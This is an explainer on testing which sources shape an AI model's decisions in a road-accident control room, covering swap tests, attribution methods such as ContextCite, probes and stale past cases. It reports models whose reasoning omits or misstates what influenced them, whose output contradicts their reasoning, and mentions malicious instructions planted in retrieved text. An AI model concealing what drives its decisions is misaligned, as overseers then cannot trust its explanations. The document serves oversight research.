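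The researchers then took the answers that matched the preference and counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to adapt to it. In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded this decision less often when the information came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1 32B. Such records were also less common with raw material than with a direct statement. A retrieved past case usually has both disadvantages, since it comes from a tool and the model has to infer what it implies for the new event.

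But a missing record doesn't prove hidden influence. Between 43% and 58% of the answers matched the preference, and because each question had two opposing sides, some would have matched anyway. The study was also about users' opinions, so its rates may not apply to recorded decisions.

A prompt that asked models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between the two routes in only seven of the 15 models. In Qwen 3.5, the gap narrowed mostly because the models became less open about information in the user's message. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

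### Asking the model to predict its own behaviour

An operator could also ask the model in advance what it would do if the manual and the past cases conflicted. Just before the last question in their scripted conversations, Camassa and Shiller asked each model whether it would follow the user's instruction or the pattern of the earlier replies. The models predicted correctly 83.5% of the time on average.

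That average makes the models look better than they are. They followed the pattern in about 73% of these trials, so a program that always predicted they would follow it would have been right just as often. The last column of the table shows such a program's accuracy for each of four models.

| Model | Predicted that it would follow the instruction | Followed the instruction | Correct predictions | Correct if one always predicts the pattern |
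|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.6% | 58.0% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 22.2% | 33.3% | 44.6% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.8% | 93.1% | 20.6% | 6.9% |

Gemini scored perfectly, but its behaviour never varied, so a fixed guess would have scored just as well. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than the fixed guess, which suggests some self-knowledge, while GPT-5.2 did worse. Llama 3.3 nearly always followed the instruction, though it nearly always predicted that it wouldn't.

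Asking for a prediction also changed what some models did. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction in 10% of trials when it wasn't asked and 33% when it was, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 41% to 14%. A tester should therefore ask for the prediction in a separate copy of the conversation. Camassa and Shiller tested predictions only for instructions to repeat a fixed word or sentence, so a model might be better or worse at predicting how it handles road accidents.

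A model's output can differ from its reasoning even when the reasoning reaches the right conclusion. In the run where Hermes-4 70B's reasoning concluded with "USA" but its output was "EU", an operator who read only the reasoning would have recorded the wrong answer. In another run, the instruction was to reply "I hate being helpful", but the scripted replies stated the opposite. The model's reasoning attributed those replies to the assistant's programming, although the researchers had written them, and the model then followed their pattern. The paper doesn't report how common such failures are. A control room can catch mismatches between reasoning and output by having a program compare the conclusion of the reasoning with the decision field.

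### When explanations are informative

An explanation can be incomplete and still help people anticipate what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a test in which an observer sees the model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts its answer to a slightly different question. A faithful explanation should make the prediction more accurate. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations helped both people and language models predict the answers, though the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the new questions. For the control room, the relevant new questions are those that reverse the manual or the recorded decisions. An explanation might help an observer predict how the model responds to a change in the weather but not how it responds to these reversals.

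There is also a good argument for trusting written reasoning when a model can't reach its answer without it, because the steps must then carry some of the information that determines the answer. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young describes, tested this by cutting reasoning short or inserting mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. A tester could change "the manual requires closure" to "the manual allows an open lane" in the model's reasoning and let it continue. If the recommendation never changes, that sentence probably had little effect on it.

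But a model can depend on its reasoning and still give a misleading account of it afterwards. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting sentences into models' reasoning, such as one giving a reason to leave Einstein out of an answer. The insertions affected the output, but the models didn't disclose this.

Some stated reasons do pass a swap test, at least in part. In the Steam example from Yao and colleagues, the model cited the similar past cases as its reason for approving, and those cases had influenced its decision. This is one example, and the researchers didn't systematically compare stated reasons with the effects they measured. Abbas and colleagues observed fuller disclosure in Qwen2.5-14B. In about a quarter of its answers, the model reported the altered fact from the passage, added the value it remembered and objected that the source seemed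 wrong. The smaller Qwen models almost never did this.

The tester can also ask the model for an explanation that can be checked directly. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models for an edit to the input that would reverse their decision, then runs them again on the edited input. For example, a control-room model might reply that it would close the road if the batteries were leaking. If the tester adds a leak to the report and the model still recommends an open lane, the explanation was wrong.

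### Comparing stated sources with tested ones

A control room can find out how far to trust its model's explanations by comparing them with the results of swap tests on a sample of events. The sample should come from ordinary work, because testing only events with suspicious explanations will make the model look worse than it is.

For each event, the tester saves the search results and runs the prompt 20 times. After each decision, the model fills in a field that names its main source as the manual, the past cases or both. The tester records the most common entry. Asking for this field might affect the decision, so the tester should also run a few events without it. If the model explains itself only in free text, two people should separately classify a sample of the explanations, because Young's results depended so much on the scoring.

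The tester then runs the prompt 20 times with the manual's rule reversed and 20 times with the recorded decisions reversed. The tester counts a source as having influenced the decision if reversing it changes the closure rate by at least 40 percentage points. With 20 runs per version, chance alone rarely produces a difference that large, but the test will miss smaller real effects. Testing 100 events takes 6,000 runs, including 20 runs of the original prompt for each event.

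Suppose 100 events with both sources in the prompt give these (invented) results:

| Source the model named | Only the manual moved the decision | Only the past cases did | Both did | Neither did | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 24 | 30 | 10 | 6 | 70 |
| Past cases | 1 | 16 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Both | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 26 | 50 | 16 | 8 | 100 |

When the model named the manual, the manual had moved the decision in 34 of 70 events (24 + 10), or 49%. It moved the decision in 42% of all events, so the operator learns very little when the model says it followed the manual. The operator learns more when the model names the past cases, which had moved the decision in 18 of 20 such events, or 90%, compared with 66% of all events. With only 20 events, the 95% interval for that 90% runs from about 70% to 97%.

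The tester should also use the table to check how often the model named the past cases when they affected the decision. They affected it in 66 events, and the model named them, alone or with the manual, in only 26 (39%). This operator could usually believe the model when it named the past cases, but couldn't conclude that they had no influence when it didn't.

The eight events in the "neither" column need further study. The model may have relied on its training or on the facts in the report, or the effects may have been too small for 20 runs to detect.

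The tester should put unseen events in a separate table. If the search returns no past cases, the main alternative to the manual is what the model learned in training, so the tester should compare the model's citations with the results of a test that uses an altered figure, such as the 340-metre closure.

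## Tracing a decision to passages, internal states and training data

Swap tests show whether the manual or the past cases changed a decision, but not which paragraph or case did. Operators need that detail to correct a source. If one wrongly recorded accident keeps making the model favour an open lane, staff can fix that record without changing the rest of the file.

Asking a model which passage most affected its decision is a poor substitute for tracing the decision. In one test in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B had to name the document whose removal would change its decision most, and it named the right one on only 26% of 200 questions.

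### Leaving out one passage at a time

The simplest method removes one passage, leaves everything else in place and measures how much less likely the model's original response becomes. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of passage $s_i$ as

$$\tau_i=\log p(R\mid Q,C)-\log p(R\mid Q,C\setminus\{s_i\}),$$

where $R$ is the response, $Q$ the question and $C$ the full set of passages. A positive score means that the passage made the response more likely, and a negative one means that it worked against it. A prompt with ten passages takes eleven calls to the model, one with everything in place and one for each removal.

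These scores require the model's probabilities, which some providers don't reveal. In that case, the tester can run each version of the prompt many times and use the closure rate instead. At 100 runs per version, testing the same ten passages takes 1,100 runs.

Two passages that are each enough to produce the decision will both score zero, as with a manual and past cases that agree. This will happen often, because a search collects similar texts. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* makes the same point about documents retrieved for a single question, which tend to overlap.

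### Removing random sets of passages

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove several passages at once. For each altered prompt, their method keeps or drops every passage with equal probability, like a coin toss. Let $v$ be the list of results, with 1 for each passage that stays and 0 for each that goes, and let $f(v)$ be the probability of the original response with that prompt. The method converts this probability into log-odds,

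$$g(v)=\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)},$$

which are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, while log-odds have no limits, so a simple sum can describe them better.

After $n$ altered prompts, the method looks for a starting value $b$ and one weight $w_j$ per passage that make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(g(v_i)-b-\sum_j w_j v_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|.$$

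The first part measures how badly the weights predict the log-odds. The second part, the LASSO penalty, penalizes every nonzero weight, so passages that hardly matter get a weight of zero. The weights are the attribution scores.

The penalty keeps the number of calls low. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that only a few sentences usually matter for any one statement, even in long texts. In theory, the number of altered prompts needed then grows in proportion to the number of passages that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of passages. In one of their examples, 32 altered prompts were enough for a text of 98 sentences. One of their datasets has about 166 sentences per article, so leave-one-out would need about 167 calls per article. With 32, ContextCite still matched or beat leave-one-out and simple scores based on attention, gradients or similar wording.

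### A worked example

Suppose the control room's prompt has one manual paragraph that requires closure and two past cases, A and B, in which a lane stayed open. The tester fits the log-odds of closing the road and gets

$$-1+2\,(\text{manual paragraph})-1.5\,(\text{case A})-1.5\,(\text{case B}),$$

where each bracket is 1 if the text is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't.

| Prompt | Log-odds of closure | Closure rate |
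|---|---|---|
| All three passages | −2 | 12% |
| Without the manual paragraph | −4 | 2% |
| Without case A | −0.5 | 38% |
| Without both cases | 1 | 73% |

The manual paragraph multiplies the odds of closure by about 7.4, and each case divides them by about 4.5. The manual paragraph has the largest effect of any single passage, but the two cases together outweigh it.

The manual looks much weaker in percentage points because the closure rate with the full prompt is already close to zero and has little room to fall. Removing the manual from that prompt lowers the rate by only 10 points, while removing case A raises it by 26. When neither case is in the prompt, removing the manual lowers the rate by 46 points, from 73% to 27%.

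The weight of −1.5 for case A combines the effects of its facts and its recorded decision. Yao and colleagues found that these effects act in opposite directions, so a case could have a weight near zero even though both effects are large. The tester can measure the decision's effect separately by leaving the facts in place and treating only the line with the recorded decision as a removable passage.

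### Checking the fit

Weights are only useful if they predict the model's decisions on prompts that the tester didn't use to calculate them. The formula above predicts log-odds of −2.5, or a closure rate of 8%, when the prompt contains only case A. If the model actually closes the road in 40% of runs with that prompt, the operator shouldn't rely on the weights.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two general checks. One removes the highest-scoring passages and measures how far the probability of the response falls. The other, the linear datamodeling score, takes a fresh set of random removals and compares their predicted order with their real order:

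$$\text{LDS}=\rho\big(\{f(v_i)\},\{\textstyle\sum_j w_j v_{ij}\}\big).$$

Here, $\rho$ is a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match perfectly. A tester should also compare the predicted and measured rates, since weights can give a mostly correct order but the wrong size for an effect.

The checks can't correct for a removal that changes the meaning of the remaining text. In the researchers' example, a text mentions John, then Charlie, and then "he". Removing the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. Similarly, if a past case begins "as in the previous accident", removing the case before it can change which accident the phrase refers to.

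The method works best when one passage has a large effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in articles, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. One wrong record among three similar ones would be harder to find.

### Passages that repeat or complete each other

A linear formula assumes that each passage adds the same amount whatever else is in the prompt. Two invented manuals show how this can fail. In one, a paragraph about battery loads and a summary both say to close the road, and either is enough. In the other, one paragraph requires closure for "class 9 loads" and another explains that batteries belong to class 9, so the model needs both. Suppose the log-odds of closure are as follows:

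| Paragraphs in the prompt | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | −2 |
| One | 2 | −2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

An ordinary linear fit, without the penalty, gives each paragraph a weight of 2 in both manuals. From the weights alone, an operator couldn't tell a harmless repetition from a rule that stops working when the search misses half of it. In the first manual, the fit predicts that deleting one paragraph will lower the closure rate from 95% to 73%, but the actual rate is 88% both before and after the deletion. The rank correlation is about 0.82 for both manuals, so the fit could easily be mistaken for a good one.

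Leave-one-out does tell these two manuals apart, since it scores each paragraph 0 in the first and 4 in the second. But it would also score a paragraph 0 if the model ignored it.

The solution is to add a term for the pair:

$$g=b+w_1v_1+w_2v_2+w_{12}v_1v_2.$$

The pair's weight $w_{12}$ is −4 when either paragraph alone is enough and 4 when the model needs both. Five passages have only 32 possible combinations, the same as the number of altered prompts ContextCite usually uses. A control room with a prompt this short can therefore test every combination and calculate each interaction directly.

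Long prompts have too many combinations of passages to test them all. *SPEX* (2025) describes a method that searches for the few interactions that matter. In one text of 128 sentences, it found the three that jointly contained the answer. For 100 passages, it needs about 20,000 calls to the model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of calls roughly tenfold. They noticed that when a group of passages matters jointly, smaller groups within it usually matter too. Their method fits decision trees, which capture this pattern well, to the model's answers on altered prompts and reads the interactions from the trees.

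ProxySPEX reproduced the models' outputs about 15% to 25% more faithfully than a linear fit. It used between 768 and 3,072 altered prompts for an input with 64 parts, and more for longer inputs. The method relies on passages that matter together also having some effect alone or in smaller groups, so it could miss combinations where they don't.

### Decisions that follow written reasoning

ContextCite can score a single sentence of a reply by holding the earlier sentences fixed, but this can hide a passage's influence. Suppose the model first writes that the manual requires closing the road for batteries, and then recommends closing it. With the first sentence fixed, the recommendation stays likely even after the tester removes the manual. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same problem in a reply that gives a man's year of birth and then his age.

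The control room can avoid this by having the model write new reasoning for every altered prompt and counting the final decisions. This requires many runs per prompt, and 100 runs for each of 32 prompts would total 3,200. A closure rate of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so the tester should add 0.5 to the count of each outcome before calculating the log-odds.

The tester can instead trace the decision to a sentence in the reasoning, then trace that sentence to a passage. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method for the first step. The number of calls it needs grows in proportion to the number of reasoning steps. On five datasets and four reasoning models, its scores matched the models' behaviour better than the scores from alternative methods did.

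### Cheaper estimates

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster by combining several shortcuts. One is to store intermediate results for text that doesn't change between prompts, which saves about half of the computation. Another is to remove whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. This works because a paragraph's score was very close to the sum of its sentences' scores, with a correlation of 0.97.

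The largest saving comes from calculating the scores with a smaller model of the same family. When small models discarded half of the passages, they kept 90% of the important ones. These results come from answering questions with documents. The shortcut is riskier for a manual and past cases, because small models often copy examples more and follow instructions less than large ones. Their scores could therefore overstate the influence of the cases on the large model.

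A newer paper, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that needs fewer model calls when a prompt has thousands of removable parts. The method treats each token's presence as a quantity that can be reduced gradually. It calculates how the output responds when the presence of many tokens changes slightly in random directions, then extrapolates to full removal. The number of calls depends on the accuracy the tester wants, not on the prompt's length. This guarantee holds only if the output responds smoothly enough to these changes, and the method needs access to the model's internals. The researchers tried it on a small task with Llama-3.2-1B, so its value for large models is still unknown.

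Attention weights are another possible shortcut, since a model already computes them, but a plain average over all heads is unreliable. This average worked almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn which heads to trust. Their method, AT2, scores a passage as

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}A_{\ell h}(s),$$

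where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to passage $s$ while the model writes its response, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is how far to rely on that head. To learn these values, the researchers used 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, or 64,000 passes through the model. After that, scoring a new response took less than half the time of a single pass. AT2 was about as accurate as a separate linear fit with many removals, even when its training examples came from a general dataset.

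A company that runs its own model and wants to check every decision could justify that initial work. One that rents a closed model can't use AT2, because it has no access to the attention weights. For closed models, including GPT-4o mini, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) proposes a local stand-in with about 181 million parameters. A stand-in this small raises the same doubt as the smaller models in AttriBoT.

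### When the model already knows the answer

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared ContextCite and AttriBoT with two other methods. TokenShapley combines Shapley-style values with comparisons of internal states. The method in *TracLLM* (2025) searches long prompts, discarding unpromising parts as it goes.

The researchers asked three open models questions about computer security and gave them six passages with each question. The first two columns of the table show how Qwen3-32B's gain in accuracy from those passages changed. The last column gives the linear datamodeling score on a different task, summarising news.

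| Method | Gain kept with only the top three passages | Gain lost without them | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 78% | 19% | 0.85 |
| TokenShapley | 84% | 24% | 0.33 |
| AttriBoT | 78% | 24% | 0.84 |
| TracLLM | 100% | 44% | 0.71 |

TracLLM was best at finding passages that helped the model answer correctly, while ContextCite was best at predicting the effects of removing passages. Trinh and colleagues point out that the last comparison favours ContextCite because ContextCite fits its weights to very similar removals. The losses in the third column are small because the remaining passages often contained the same information.

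The main experiment examined training as a competing source. Three of the six passages for each question came from documents the researchers had used to fine-tune the model, and the other three contained material it had not seen. The methods ranked the passages quite differently after fine-tuning, and agreement with the earlier rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell the two kinds of passage apart. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the four methods was designed for this, and the researchers had to add their own rule for turning scores into labels, so a different rule might improve the result somewhat. But it wouldn't change the underlying problem that deleting a passage from the prompt doesn't delete the same knowledge from the weights.

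A low score for the paragraph about battery loads may therefore mean that the model did not use it, or that the model had already learned in training that closure is sensible. Replacing the paragraph with an unusual rule, such as the 340-metre closure, helps to distinguish these explanations.

### What internal measurements add

All these methods compare prompts with outputs. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that this isn't enough to judge a citation, because a model can write identical text whether it took a fact from a document or from memory. This is true of a single reply, but altering the prompt can often reveal which source the model used. Internal measurements can also show whether the manual's rule was represented in the model before it gave an answer that went against the rule.

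A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors. The tester runs many prompts, half with a manual that requires closure and half with one that requires an open lane, and saves the vector $h$ just before each decision. The probe then learns values $u$ and $c$ for

$$P(\text{the manual requires closure}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u\cdot h+c)}}.$$

If it identifies the right manual for events it wasn't trained on, the vectors contain that information.

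However, a model may not use the information a probe detects. Jiao and colleagues' probes detected both the correct and the wrong operation inside models that could give only one answer. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes related work in which knowledge from training and knowledge from the prompt were present at the same time and took largely separate routes through the model's attention heads. Failing to detect information is only weak evidence that it is missing, since the tester may have looked in the wrong layer.

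To find out whether the model uses an internal state, the tester has to change it. Activation replacement, or activation patching, starts with two prompts that differ only in the recorded decisions. The tester saves an internal vector while the model reads the version with closures, then inserts it at the same point while the model reads the version with open lanes. If $g_C$ and $g_O$ are the normal log-odds of closure for the two versions and $g_P$ the log-odds after the replacement, the share of the difference that the vector carries over is

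$$\frac{g_P-g_O}{g_C-g_O}.$$

Suppose the log-odds of closure are 2 when the recorded decisions are closures and −2 when they left the lanes open. Replacing the vector in the open-lane case with the one from the closure case raises the log-odds from −2 to 1. That is 3/4 of the difference between the two cases, so this vector is enough to carry most of the effect of the recorded decisions.

The interpretation of this number depends on where it was measured. In the last layer, the vector from which the model produces its decision carries the whole difference, so testing it reveals nothing new. A share of zero doesn't prove that a component is unimportant, because other components may perform the same function. Attention heads, like passages, can also act jointly. Butler and colleagues found such interactions in Llama-3.1-8B and could remove more heads by accounting for them than by using a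 linear fit.

A control room with an open model could use the two methods together. If a probe finds the manual's rule and the model still follows the cases, the search and the wording probably worked, and the problem is how the model weighs the two sources. If the probe fails on these runs but works on others, the model may never have represented the rule internally. Substituting vectors that carry the rule would then show whether representing it would have changed the decision.

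### Estimating the influence of training documents

In principle, the way to measure a training document's effect is to train the model again without it. That is far too expensive for a large model, so researchers estimate the result. An influence function asks how the model would change if one document counted slightly more in training. If $z$ is the document, $L$ the training loss, $\hat\theta$ the model's weights and $F$ the log-probability of the decision, the estimate is

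$$I(z)=-\nabla F(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The first factor shows which changes in the weights make the decision more likely. The last factor is the direction of weight change that raises the loss on the document, so training on the document pushes the weights the opposite way. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss and corrects for how easily the weights move in each direction. For a model with 8 billion parameters, $H$ would have 64 quintillion entries, so every practical version of the method approximates it.

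*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), by Ruis and colleagues, used influence functions to estimate which training documents affected models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical reasoning questions. For factual questions, the influential documents often contained the answer. For reasoning questions they usually didn't, but many demonstrated a method, for example with a formula or code. The same documents also tended to influence answers to different reasoning questions of the same type. This suggests that models can learn procedures from training, as well as individual facts and cases.

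A model might therefore have learned a general way of handling dangerous loads from thousands of public emergency guides, with no single guide responsible for its decision. But Ruis and colleagues did not study how a model chooses between a manual and past cases that contradict it, which is quite different from solving an equation.

*Under the Influence* (2026) objects that earlier studies of pretraining data, including the one just described, did not explicitly verify that high-scoring documents have the relevant property. A document could score highly because it shares some other feature with the question. For instance, a page of worked equations might score highly for its layout rather than its method.

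*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing data or giving it more weight. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) summarises work in which models fine-tuned on the examples with the highest estimated influence did about as well as models fine-tuned on the same number of random examples.

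*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundancy lowers the performance of training data attribution too, as do distracting documents. Some tests of attribution measure success by whether the scores predict how a retrained model behaves, and others by whether the scores rank known supporting documents first.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) proposes an alternative to influence functions, which trains one copy of the model towards a response and another away from it, then ranks training documents by how much the loss on each one changes. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

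The more convincing studies change the training data and observe the result. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces internal components to training examples, then tests whether those examples change how the components form. It also cites Qin and colleagues, who found that the complexity and diversity of training data affect whether a model learns shortcuts or systematic rules.

A customer of a closed model can't do any of this, because influence estimates need the model's weights, its gradients and the training documents. The control room can still measure how the model decides when it is given no source and whether it applies an altered figure, but it can't trace the result to particular training documents. An exception is a model that the company has fine-tuned on its own past cases. The company knows that data, and the dataset is fairly small, so it could train a second version without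 the suspicious cases and compare the two.

### Methods compared

The call counts for the methods that alter prompts apply only if the provider reveals the probability of a decision. If it doesn't, or if the model reasons before deciding, each call must be repeated many times to estimate that probability.

| Method | Access needed | Model calls | What it can show | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
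| Leaving out one passage at a time | Prompts and outputs | One per passage, plus one | The effect of removing each passage from the full prompt | Passages that repeat each other all score zero |
| Testing every combination | Prompts and outputs | $2^n$ for $n$ passages | Every interaction between passages | Removing a passage changes the meaning of the text around it |
| ContextCite | Prompts and outputs | About 32 | The approximate effect of removing any set of passages | The weights look the same whether two passages repeat or complete each other |
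| ProxySPEX | Prompts and outputs | Hundreds to thousands | Which passages matter together | It misses a group whose smaller parts have no effect |
| Learned attention weights (AT2) | Attention weights | About 64,000 once, then less than one per response | A quick estimate of each passage's effect | A single score per passage hides interactions |
| Probe | Internal vectors | One per example, often thousands | Whether information is present in the model | The model has the information but doesn't use it |
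| Activation replacement | Ability to read and change internal vectors | Two, plus one per replacement | Whether an internal state affects the decision | Other components compensate, so an important one seems not to matter |
| Influence estimates | Weights, gradients and training data | A gradient calculation for each document examined | Which training documents may have shaped the decision | A document scores highly because of an incidental similarity |

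## Deciding which source should govern, and making it so

A swap test can show that past cases changed a recommendation, and tracing can identify which case had the most influence. That influence is a fault if the operator wants the manual applied strictly, but not if the operator wants new events handled like old ones. Someone therefore has to decide which source should govern before using these results to judge a model.

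### The argument for the manual

The manual has authority because someone responsible for the road approved it, whereas a past case shows only what one operator did on one day. The manual is also easy to revise. If the highway company decides that battery loads require closure, it can edit one paragraph, while 500 old decisions in the file stay as they were. Written rules also support equal treatment, because drivers and haulage firms can read them in advance and check whether staff applied them to everyone. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) points out that large online platforms need clear content rules partly because users' trust depends on consistency.

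*BabelSafe* (2026) provides some evidence that models can take on added rules. Its safety classifier, which receives the relevant policy rules with each item, did about equally well on rules from the first stage of its training and rules from a later stage. On the simplest queries, the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms, was 0.97 for both. However, its developers had trained it on both sets, and an added rule is easier to learn than one that reverses an old rule.

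The main weakness of written rules is that they have to use general words to cover situations their writers haven't seen. Two careful operators can disagree about whether a lane is "safely" open, so the same paragraph can produce unequal treatment. A model that applies the text strictly may also refuse exceptions that most people would make. The company can amend a paragraph that gives bad results, which helps with situations that recur but doesn't help an operator dealing with an overturned lorry now.

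### The argument for past cases

Many policies leave part of the decision open, as Steam's does for refunds outside the usual limits. Earlier decisions may be the best guide to how the company uses that discretion. Past cases also reveal unwritten practices. Chen and Zhang cite research showing that online communities often moderate by norms missing from their published guidelines. When the drafters of a manual overlooked a situation, a similar case at least shows how someone handled one like it.

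A record shows what someone did, which may have been wrong. If a system stores its own results, the mistake can spread. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* describes how a faulty record influences the result of a new task, which is then stored and influences later tasks. A single careless decision could become established practice without anyone choosing it. Courts also rely on precedent, but they have appeals and can overrule earlier decisions. A file of past cases has no way to correct mistakes unless the operator builds one.

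### Rules and precedents in online communities

Chen and Zhang compared the two sources on tasks that depend on a group's norms. The tasks were to keep or remove comments for three Reddit communities, and to rate how toxic posts were from 1 to 5 for two groups of social media users. In one condition, the language model received the written guidelines. In the other, a search found the 15 most similar past items, and the model separately judged whether each was relevant to the new one. A program then took the most common decision among the relevant items.

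The model was 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points more accurate with past decisions in four of the five groups. In the fifth, a community that discusses personal conflicts, the gain of 10.6 points could have been due to chance. People who did the same tasks showed the same pattern, with gains of 16.0 to 23.3 points in those four groups.

The standard of accuracy favoured past cases, though. For the Reddit comments, the right answer was whatever the moderators had done, and the past cases came from the same record of moderation. If moderators regularly ignored a guideline, a model that applied it would lose points. The toxicity task also put the rules at a disadvantage, because it used the same guidelines for both groups, even though they rate posts differently. The results are good evidence that past decisions help predict a community's judgment, but not that the community was right to depart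 from its guidelines.

The experiment also can't show which source a model follows when it has both, since no prompt contained both. In the condition with past cases, the model never made the final decision, because the program counted the votes. The counting seems to have mattered. In the four groups where it had helped, people who read the past cases and then decided freely did no better than people with the guidelines. In the fifth group, they did better by 20 points. The samples were small, with only ten comments from one community, and although the final version of the paper appeared in 2025, it used GPT-4 Turbo, now several generations old.

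### A standard for each kind of event

The arguments for the two sources apply to different events, so an operator doesn't have to choose one source for everything. The manual can govern where it gives a definite answer, and past cases can guide the choice where it leaves one. Once the operator has adopted this standard, a swap test has a right result:

| Event | Source that should govern | Effect of reversing the rule | Effect of reversing the recorded decisions |
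|---|---|---|---|
| The manual gives a definite answer | The manual | The recommendation reverses | None |
| The manual leaves a choice | Valid past cases, within the manual's limits | None, unless it changes those limits | The recommendation shifts |
| The manual has no rule, but the file has a close case | The past case, until someone writes a rule | There is no rule to reverse | The recommendation shifts |
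| There is no rule and no close case | A person | There is no rule to reverse | None, because the model refers the event |

In the invented swap test for the overturned lorry, reversing the manual changed the closure rate by 20 points and reversing the recorded decisions changed it by 60. The manual required closure for battery loads, so by this standard reversing the manual should have changed the rate by 100 points and reversing the decisions should have had no effect. If the manual had left the choice to the operator on duty, the company might have wanted the recorded decisions to have a 60-point effect.

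### When the rule changes after the cases

Suppose that until March the manual required operators to keep one lane open if the batteries were intact. Operators did so in January and February, and the file contains three such cases. In March, the company changes the rule to require closure for every battery load. The next prompt contains the new rule and three past cases that all conflict with it.

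These cases are particularly misleading because the operators followed the manual, so an audit of their decisions would find no error. The search will still rank the cases highly because the facts match. A model could also infer from the three decisions that staff make an exception for intact batteries, which would have been reasonable if the cases had been recorded in April.

Lawyers face the same problem, because anyone who cites a case must first check that it is still "good law". *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, includes one on recognising when a court overrules an earlier decision.

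In one simulation, a system did worse with outdated records than with none. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, describe a memory that stores each experience under a key, such as a type of task, together with what worked. They reversed which choice was right without telling the system. During the reversal, the system succeeded 21.0% of the time with a memory that kept every record active, 30.9% with no memory, and 95.0% with a memory that revoked contradicted records. Fixed programs made the decisions in this test, so the results don't show how strongly a language model would follow outdated cases.

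The details of the revocation rule show why a simple count of successes and failures isn't enough. If a record has worked $s$ times and failed $f$ times, the system estimates the chance that it is still valid as

$$q=\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

and revokes the record when $q$ falls below 0.3. A record with 20 successes would need 49 failures to reach that point. Zhou and colleagues therefore also revoke a record when its recent success rate falls below 0.34. With three recent outcomes, two failures are enough.

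Control room staff know when the manual changes, so they don't have to wait for failures. They can store with each case the paragraph and manual version that applied. When someone amends a paragraph, the software lists every case decided under it and removes those cases from the ordinary search. The records should stay in an archive, as they do in TEPA, so staff can still explain old decisions.

Some old cases may be worth bringing back with a new decision under the current rule. This is possible only if the record contains the facts the new rule depends on. If the new rule distinguishes leaking from intact batteries and the old reports don't mention leaks, those cases should stay in the archive.

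A less drastic option is to leave an old case in the prompt with a note that its rule no longer applies. Tian and colleagues found that when a correct earlier exception had misled agents, writing each item's current status next to it removed most of the effect and helped more than restating the rule. But the status nearly gave the agent the answer, and a note that a case is outdated reveals less. A tester can check whether the note works by running the new rule with three outdated cases, with and without it. Chen and Zhang's results don't help here, because they confirmed from archived pages that the communities' guidelines hadn't changed significantly during the study period.

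### Searching procedures first

An operator can give written procedures priority in the search, before the model weighs any evidence. *SiriusHelper* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for users of Tencent's data platform. For specialised faults, the assistant searches written procedures first, then internal documents, then the web, and finally relies on what the model learned in training. After each search, a planning model decides whether it has enough evidence or should move to the next source.

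The researchers tested this on 100 difficult faults whose causes engineers had identified. The assistant found the right cause in 73% of them when it searched the levels in order and in 67% when it searched everything together. Without the procedures, the figure was 63%. Searching in order also took fewer rounds, 1.30 on average instead of 1.63. The researchers tested each fault once, and a gap of six faults in 100 could easily be due to chance.

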